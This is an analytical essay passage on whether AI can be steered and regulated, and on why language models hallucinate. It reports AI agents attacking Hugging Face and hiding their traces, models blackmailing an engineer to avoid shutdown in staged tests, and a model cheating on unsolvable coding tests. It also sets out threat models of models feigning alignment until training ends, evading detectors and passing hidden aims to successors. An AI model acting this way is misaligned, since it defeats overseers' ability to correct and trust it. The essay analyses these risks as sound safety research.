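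Kapoor and Narayanan concede the main point. They write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. This is a larger concession than it may appear. Their series of tests was meant to come before a system gained access to anything important, but these agents reached outside systems while OpenAI was still training or testing them, before any customer had decided whether to trust them.

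Competition could explain some of the carelessness. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition pushes organisations to use AI faster than they can control it. They argue this from incentives rather than measurements, and the incidents cannot show what a typical organisation does. A better test of the premise would be to count how many organisations let agents spend money or change live systems without approval, and check whether they withdraw that permission after something goes wrong.

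The premise does not cover criminals or armed forces. Criminals don't wait for a system to be proven reliable, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Armed forces may accept risks that a hospital would not. The 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI, where one mistake could do the most damage.

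The tests would also do little to stop a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can look inside the system, use other AI to help detect deception, and protect what it might attack. These are real advantages, but the value of looking inside depends on how well researchers can interpret a neural network.

### What ordinary regulation can handle

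Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about careless companies by pointing out that the problem is not new. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all competed at the expense of safety, because other people bore much of the harm. Governments ended these races with inspections, standards and liability, which made neglect expensive. Similarly, in the self-driving car industry, Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. On this view, an accident with an AI agent is a reason to write a rule for such agents.

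The law needed for this is incomplete. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially for the company that developed the model. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make companies clearly liable for their agents, which implies that current law leaves this in doubt.

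Narayanan and Kapoor also describe social media as a case where ordinary regulation did badly. Companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually find out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is hard to prove that a feed caused a teenager's depression or a country's polarisation. The cause is also fairly easy to trace when an AI agent deletes a database, but harder to establish when a chatbot slowly feeds someone's delusions.

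Liability is also limited when the possible harm is very large, because a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Beyond a certain point, the threat of a lawsuit no longer makes the company more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, writing that it is little consolation if a reckless company eventually goes bankrupt but also destroys civilisation. They would prevent such a catastrophe by spreading power among many systems and strengthening the targets those systems could attack.

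They oppose emergency restrictions on which models companies may release. In the May 2026 essay they call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause it, and bypasses the normal legislative process. MIRI's halt would meet at least the first two criteria. Marcus's recall is harder to classify because it would respond to incidents that OpenAI's own agents had caused, much like a recall of cars, but would also apply to companies whose agents had caused no incidents.

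The disagreement is partly about how to respond to a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. But the comparison also supports acting early. Astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring, and if they had found that the asteroid would hit, governments would have needed the remaining years to prepare.

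Ordinary regulation also depends on regulators learning from small accidents before a large one happens. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that they can, and think the 2026 incidents support this. The agents were "incompetent at hiding their traces", and their behaviour became widely known while they were far from causing serious harm. Public reaction was fierce even though the damage was relatively small. A theory that the first serious sign of trouble will already be a disaster would not have predicted this.

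The finding about hidden traces has a weakness, though, because investigators can only study the incidents they discover. Agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the record, so agents in general would seem worse at hiding them than they are. Companies could estimate how many incidents they miss by planting realistic violations in their own logs, unannounced, and counting how many their human and automated reviewers catch.

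## The view that models are already fairly easy to steer

Narayanan and Kapoor want safeguards around models partly because they doubt that anyone can make the models behave as intended. Other optimists think developers already do this fairly well. They think models have mostly done what their developers intended, and they expect developers to correct the well-known failures.

In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, published an early statement of this view, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope's reason, according to Oregon State University's profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, is that many arguments people made before capable AI existed "turned out to be totally wrong". Others have since become more hopeful. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because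 he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

### Parents and developers

Belrose and Pope compare developers with parents. Parents cannot see or edit a child's brain cells, so they rely on setting an example and on rewards and punishments. Most children still grow up reasonably considerate. Developers have far better tools, because they can read and change every parameter of a model.

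The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the main steps of Belrose and Pope's argument in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The two argue that developers choose everything the model receives as input. Developers can also reset its memory after each experiment and rerun the experiment with one detail changed, which no psychologist can do with a person. Belrose and Pope also argue that the training algorithm, gradient descent, works against secret plans because it adjusts each parameter in whichever direction improves the training score. A model that is plotting murder must use some of its parameters for the plot. Using those parameters for the task instead would improve the score, so training should repurpose them. Belrose and Pope count jailbreaks as one more way of controlling a model.

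The claim about secret plans is the boldest, and it depends on whether plotting puts the model at a disadvantage during training. Suppose a model occasionally checks whether it could seize power unnoticed, and in training the answer is always no. The check never changes an output, so removing it would improve the score very little. Pope has replied to arguments like this that training favours the shortest computation that solves a task. Doing the task directly is shorter than holding a secret goal and working out that doing the task serves it. This is plausible for answering a question, but less obviously true of a job that takes weeks and requires the model to plan around its own goals anyway.

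Byrnes points out that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is mainly evidence that AI would be hard to steer if it learned as brains do. Such a system would also change its own parameters as it thought, and developers could not run the same experiment on it twice. Byrnes therefore wanted Belrose and Pope to disown their essay if powerful AI turned out to be unlike today's language models. Belrose refused, arguing that the essay's argument holds wherever developers can optimize a system's internals directly. But much of their evidence comes from language models, and it would lose most of its value if LeCun succeeded in replacing those models.

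Having access to the parameters also doesn't mean understanding them. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote of a "huge gap" between the two in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Byrnes illustrates the gap with a model that reliably answers "apple" where "banana" would have been just as good. Explaining why might take decades, whereas aircraft designers can usually explain quickly why a plane tends to pitch to the left.

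Three years later the gap is narrower but still there. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, long aimed to explain their mechanisms completely, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proven difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

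This weakens Belrose and Pope's argument less than it may seem to, because gradient descent requires access to the parameters but not an understanding of them. A developer who has found a bad behaviour can train against it without knowing how the model produces it. But the developer has to find the behaviour first, which is hard if it appears only in situations nobody has tested.

### The everyday record

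Garriga-Alonso thinks models are fairly easy to steer largely because of pretraining. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it was hard to see how anyone would teach them what "harmless" means. A language model picks up such concepts from human text. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that after pretraining, a model "understands human values fairly innately". Anthropic's constitution for Claude depends on this, since written principles can only guide a model that already understands the words.

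Ordinary use mostly supports his view. Claude Opus 5 very rarely tried to get around restrictions when it worked inside Anthropic. Even the staged blackmail tests of 2025 give his view some support. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, and chose harm once the researchers had removed those options.

The record is worse on tasks at the limit of a model's ability. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 coding problems that had no legitimate solution and told it to report this, not to write code just to pass the tests. It cheated 35% of the time. It presumably understood the instruction, so a model can understand what people want and still not do it. There had also been real incidents by December 2026. Lindsey lists exploits by Claude and other systems against real people and computers, and attempts to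 cover up forbidden actions. These are a tiny share of all use, so ordinary users still rarely meet hostile behaviour, but they mostly ask for things that a model can do honestly.

### Barak's four graphs

Boaz Barak's position is more mixed, though he is often counted among the optimists. The graphs in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* are "fake" because he drew them from intuition rather than data. One shows capabilities rising exponentially. Another shows alignment rising too, by several measures, including how well models comply with their developer's specification. But the stakes rise faster than alignment, because companies use more capable models for more important work. The gap between how aligned models are and how aligned they need to be can therefore grow even as alignment improves.

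Barak's best news is that alignment is still improving, though many people would have expected it to stall by now. RLHF relies on people judging a model's answers, and he thinks models arguably already produce more than people can reliably judge. Progress has continued, in his view, because developers can use models to monitor other models. This works only while the monitors are honest. Barak saw no very significant scheming or collusion in March 2026, but he warned that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a good deal about their situation.

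Four months later, one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that its peers were doing the same. Copying peers is very different from conspiring to fool a monitor, but a monitor that goes along with the models it watches is of little use, whatever the cause.

The last graph is about society, which Barak thinks is not preparing for AI at all. He calls this the worst news in the four graphs and perhaps the best argument for a pause, though he doubts that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time well.

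Barak and Garriga-Alonso disagree about whether today's models are aligned well enough to hand the rest of the alignment work to AI. Garriga-Alonso argues by induction that current models are well aligned and that each model can help align a slightly more capable successor. Barak expects alignment to take many rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea that an AI could supply, and in the meantime companies will keep giving AI more consequential jobs, including AI research.

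### How far training carries over

Training cannot cover every situation, so whether models are easy to steer depends on how far good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues measured this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test used three staged scenarios where the model could get its way by blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads a company's emails, learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and can threaten to expose him. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

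The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses to the same sort of dilemma, with the model also reasoning about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Roughly tripling the amount of training text, to 85 million tokens, brought it down to about 1%.

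Another set of training examples did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In these, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or dodging oversight, and the model, which has no tools and takes no action, gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The most important step was the last, in which Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

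On a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misconduct, training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Something similar happened with released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, a problem that a developer looking only at the blackmail score would have missed.

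Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, so they think that when the model acted alone in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about rebellious machines. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. To change what the model fell back on, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. None of these targeted the blackmail scenario, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

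These results are impressive, with two reservations. The advice differs from the test mainly in form, since both concern the temptation to break rules to reach a goal. The researchers also tried many variants of their training data while watching the test score, so some of the success may come from picking variants that happened to suit that test. The audit is better evidence because it covers more kinds of conduct.

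In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the benchmark scores and tried again. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits made up of long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This suggests that it is becoming fairly easy to steer models away from failures that somebody has already described and can measure.

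Yet in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be reconciled with *Teaching Claude Why*, which came from the same company seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the obvious kind of training generalizes poorly. They found a better kind that worked on the tests they ran, but they did not claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat when other parts of its training reward cheating. As companies add more training on long practical tasks, rewarded cheating becomes a larger source of bad behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes faults other than blackmail in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

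Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They found out which examples would carry over by training on them and checking the results. Their first attempt used only correct responses, and they were surprised by how little effect it had. Developers can evidently get good behaviour to spread, but they cannot yet predict how far, and they have only predictions to rely on in situations nobody has tested.

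### Why Hubinger is still worried

Evan Hubinger, who called Bing Chat "blatantly, aggressively misaligned" in 2023, now works at Anthropic and considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection and what an average person would want. He finds the choice close and would probably pick Claude.

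Hubinger places the difficulty of alignment on a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to settling whether P equals NP. If developers only have to train away faults they can see, he puts the problem near the steam engine and expects them to solve it. But he thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo, and that the good behaviour of present models is little evidence either way.

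One reason is that correcting a model requires someone to know when it has gone wrong. When Hubinger wrote, a person with enough time could still read through what a model had done and judge it. The faults of a system much more capable than its overseers may be too subtle for anyone to catch.

Another is that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to spot, because models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning and researchers could invent scenarios that brought those intentions out. Reading a model's reasoning is already becoming less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

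Hubinger also expects the kind of misalignment to change as models get stronger. A pretrained model can play many characters, including its own guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. Training does not favour that character in a weak model, which plays it badly and scores poorly, but a stronger model could play it well. Hubinger thinks blackmail comes from characters modelled on fiction about AI. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues later found, and training on better fiction did help. It might not help against a character that draws little on fiction. Garriga-Alonso doubts that such a character would be coherent, since no superintelligence wrote any of the training text. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned characters at 10–15%.

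He put the chance of a catastrophe from training on long tasks at 20–25%, and he still considers this the most worrying route. Suppose a company trains an AI to run businesses and scores it by profit over several years. Money, influence and staying in operation all raise the score, so training favours a system that consistently seeks them. A system with lasting goals has a reason to behave as its developers want until training ends, so that they don't change its goals. Once it does this, its score no longer depends on its actual goals, so training doesn't correct them.

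Garriga-Alonso disputes the last two steps. He expects that a model that is already decent when this training begins will accept correction. He also notes that, besides judging results, developers can inspect a model's internal activity and have other models read its reasoning. Hubinger agrees that this describes current models, but he thinks developers could detect misalignment and still be unable to remove it, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade detection.

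### Work that nobody can check

The main reply to the optimists predates most of their evidence. In 2023 a commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* asked readers to suppose that every AI smarter than people is deceptive, but turns on them only when doing work they could hardly oversee. Such systems would pass every test on work that people can check. This scenario doesn't show that AI will behave that way. A second commenter agreed with the first and saw reasonable hopes of aligning systems step by step as they grow smarter, but thought it was wrong to put the risk of failure below 1% without a concrete plan.

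AI research is the obvious example of such work. Suppose a model chooses the training data for its successor. People can see whether the code runs and whether the successor scores well, but they may be unable to tell that the data will make the successor loyal to the model that trained it. Hubinger worries about this more than about a sudden seizure of power, because a misaligned model that couldn't take over itself could still pass its aims on to a successor that could. Garriga-Alonso's induction would then pass misalignment from each model to the next as easily as alignment.

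Barak would answer that developers have already gone past what people can reliably supervise, and that alignment kept improving. But so far the work has mostly been hard to supervise because there is too much of it, rather than because people can't understand it. A million lines of ordinary code are too many to read, but a person can pick any hundred of them and see whether the automated monitor judged them correctly. No one can check the monitor this way on work that no person understands. Success at monitoring large amounts of understandable work is a good sign that monitoring will also work when people can't understand what is being monitored, but it doesn't test whether it will.

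Researchers can come closer to a test by having non-experts with AI assistance supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, and then having the experts mark the results. Garriga-Alonso cites such work as evidence that his induction holds. Ryan Greenblatt also told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, though he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. These experiments cannot settle what happens at that point, because someone has to know the right answers to mark the results.

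## Whether hallucination is a lack of knowledge or a failure of control

Hallucinations are easier to judge than the research that worries Hubinger, because somebody usually knows the right answer. They can therefore help test the third step of the safety researchers' argument, which depends on failures that did not come simply from a lack of ability. A model that invents a stranger's birthday doesn't know the date. Whether this is a failure of control depends on whether the model could have admitted not knowing, and whether its developer had trained or told it to.

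For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn. The researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, argue that such errors occur because pretraining makes some false statements likely and the scores that developers use afterwards reward guessing. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with newer models.

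### Why pretraining produces false statements

A model can repeat falsehoods from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if everything in that text were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels plausible statements as valid or not. Half of the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are random false ones.

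A language model can serve as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let *E* be the number of plausible false statements and *V* the number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the shares of the model's writing and of the training text that the classifier accepts. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is small too, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

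An invented case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model has failed to learn some true statements that make up 30% of the training text, so it gives each of them a probability below the threshold. The classifier wrongly rejects them all. True statements make up only half of its test, so these mistakes amount to 15% of the test. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the statements it writes also come from below the threshold. Nearly all of these are false, because each true statement there has a tiny probability and the false ones vastly outnumber them. These false statements therefore make up about 30% of what the model writes, twice the 15% of the test that the classifier got wrong by rejecting true statements.

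Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it minimizes the model's average −log *p*. If a model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce this average.

The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on a particular type of network. This matters for the deep-learning critics because a new architecture would make the same kind of error if developers still fitted it closely to a finite body of text. The number of errors would depend on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but they are more likely to get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern.

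### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a developer could in principle estimate the error rate by counting. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday is stated only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

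Alan Turing used the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a naturalist records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, the 20 million birthdays that appear only once in the text suggest that about a fifth of the birthdays people ask about never appeared in it. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but for those it never saw it can only guess a date, and it will be right one time in 365.

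The exact bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate. For birthdays they are 2/364, δ, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the corrections total about 2 percentage points, so the minimum error rate is about 18%. This bound holds with at least 99% probability. With one million examples the corrections would total about 12 points, so the bound is informative only for large bodies of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound couldn't be raised by much. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

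Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove these errors. A calibrated model writes "I don't know" about as often as the people in its training text did, but their ignorance has little to do with the model's.

The bound applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could answer whatever those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor imitation of human writing, so its δ would be large. Developers use post-training to move models partway toward such a program, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

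This makes the proof less useful to safety researchers than it first appears, because evidence about control has to come from models that developers have tried to make honest, and Galactica was not one of them.

### Why guessing survives later training

Developers can use post-training to teach models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undo much of this work through the benchmarks they use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

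The researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". WildBench gave a little, but could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with factual errors. The problem extends beyond trivia. SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, gives the same mark for admitting to being stuck as for submitting a broken repair.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

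This explanation is plausible but indirect. Evaluations influence which data, methods and versions developers choose, but they do not directly cause hallucinations, as OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model on ordinary scores and another on scores that penalize errors, which would have measured how much the incentive matters. OpenAI faced the same leaderboards when it released GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions, and this suggests that developers can resist the pressure.

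### When an answer is worth the risk

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and some Indian entrance exams have done. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t* should therefore set *L* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

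For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering gains a model 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while at 70% confidence it loses 0.2. The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues also suggest that examiners state the scoring in each question. A single hidden penalty for wrong answers would suit some uses and not others, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If the question gives the penalty, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and avoid guessing when a mistake would be harmful.

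### Signs that a model is unsure

A rule about confidence is useful only if the model can distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones. Marcus denies that language models can do this. If he is right, every hallucination is a capability failure, because the model could not have detected when it should abstain.

GPT-4 provided early evidence against him. Before reinforcement learning, its confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated, so options it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Graphs that OpenAI published in 2023, and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its calibration was worse afterwards. The pretrained model therefore had useful information about its own reliability, and training that OpenAI meant to improve the model distorted that information. Calibration in this sense is different from δ, which compares the model's writing with its training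 text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still have a large δ.

A model's probabilities for the options A to D don't prove that it can put its doubts into words. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies from 2022 onwards in which researchers could partly predict whether a model was right, either by asking it or by reading its internal activity. This agrees with Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude Opus 5 sometimes stated an answer confidently while being unsure of it.

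In a more direct test, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess at every SimpleQA question, and it declined only 1.5% of them. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, overtaking o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It got only about 9% of the extra questions right, compared with 43% of the questions it answered without the instruction. It had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, and one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated those abstentions.

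The researchers also tested a check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, then gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The check added no knowledge, but GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

A second attempt therefore disagreed with about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, which is a sign of doubt. The figure was similar for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but only about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it was probably more confident in the errors it still made. The check shows that a developer can make a product abstain more often. It is weaker evidence that the model could have abstained unaided, because a model writing a single answer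 has no access to what it would have written on another attempt.

In a further experiment, the researchers stated in each question how much credit the model would get for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. With half a point for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, all four models did better than when they weren't told the scoring. Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models adjusted to the stakes, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, where all four would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

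### Measuring knowledge and abstention separately

SimpleQA questions normally come without instructions on whether to guess. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, includes clear ones. Its difficult questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models must answer from memory, without searching the web. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt, which asks models to be clear when they don't know and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that gives a wrong answer on this test may therefore also be disobeying an instruction.

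The benchmark reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that knows little can therefore have a lower hallucination rate than one that knows a lot, if it usually admits when it doesn't know an answer and the other model guesses.

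In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%.

Out of every 100 questions, Fable got 68 right and 22 wrong, for a net score of 46. It abstained or was partly correct on the other 10, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and abstained or was partly correct on the other 36. Argon got at most about four wrong, but it must have got fewer than half right, because it was not among the top three on net score.

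Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway. Fable's higher hallucination rate could therefore mean that its developer judged users' needs differently. But the prompt in this test had already specified which kind of mistake to avoid.

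Abstaining takes no knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. When the benchmark launched, a program that declined every question would have had a net score of zero, and only three of the 36 models tested scored higher. A model abstains well when it declines the questions it would get wrong and still answers the others.

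Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) noted in its launch results that models with more knowledge were not better at abstaining. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about 49 per 100 questions asked. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100. If hallucination came simply from ignorance, Haiku should have given more wrong answers than GPT-5.

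Google's models show how quickly hallucination can fall. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which works out to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 5 wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Between the two tests, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But harder questions should have led to more wrong answers, and a modest gain in knowledge could not have prevented 35 of them. Most of the improvement must have come from abstaining more often.

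That improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, because the prompt told the model that silence was better than a mistake. People rarely tell a chatbot this, and a model could have learned to abstain mainly when its instructions resemble those of a test. Artificial Analysis could check by asking the same questions again without that instruction.

### Three sources of hallucination

The evidence points to three sources of hallucination, which can combine in a single answer.

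The simplest cause of hallucination is missing knowledge. If a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, was not in the training text and follows no pattern, the model can get it right only by luck.

In other cases the information is available but the model represents it poorly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text as tokens, not letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues suspect that invented references to books and articles have the same cause. Most publications are mentioned in many places, so the singleton rate should be low, but a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

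The remaining source is rewarded guessing, where training teaches the model to answer even when it has some sign that it is probably wrong. Missing knowledge and poor representation explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. DeepSeek-V3 didn't know Kalai's birthday, but it gave a date even when told to answer only if it knew.

Rewarded guessing is the only one of these that can support a claim about control, and only if the model had a usable sign of doubt and had been trained or told to abstain. Some false answers don't meet the first condition. A model that has read a popular misconception many times may repeat it in every attempt, so the check for agreement would not catch it. Nothing in the model's behaviour suggests that it could have recognised the error. About a third of GPT-5's errors passed the check, and these may be of this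 kind.

The models that kept answering when errors were heavily penalized are harder to classify. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, for example by treating 60% as 90%, which would be a capability failure. Or they may have represented the uncertainty internally and answered anyway, which would be a control failure. Researchers could try to separate these by training a simple program to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. They would then ask the model AA-Omniscience questions and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know the answer. If the program predicted failure for most of the wrong answers, the model had the information it needed and didn't use it. If the program overestimated the model's accuracy as much as the model did, the information was probably missing, though a better program might still find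 it.

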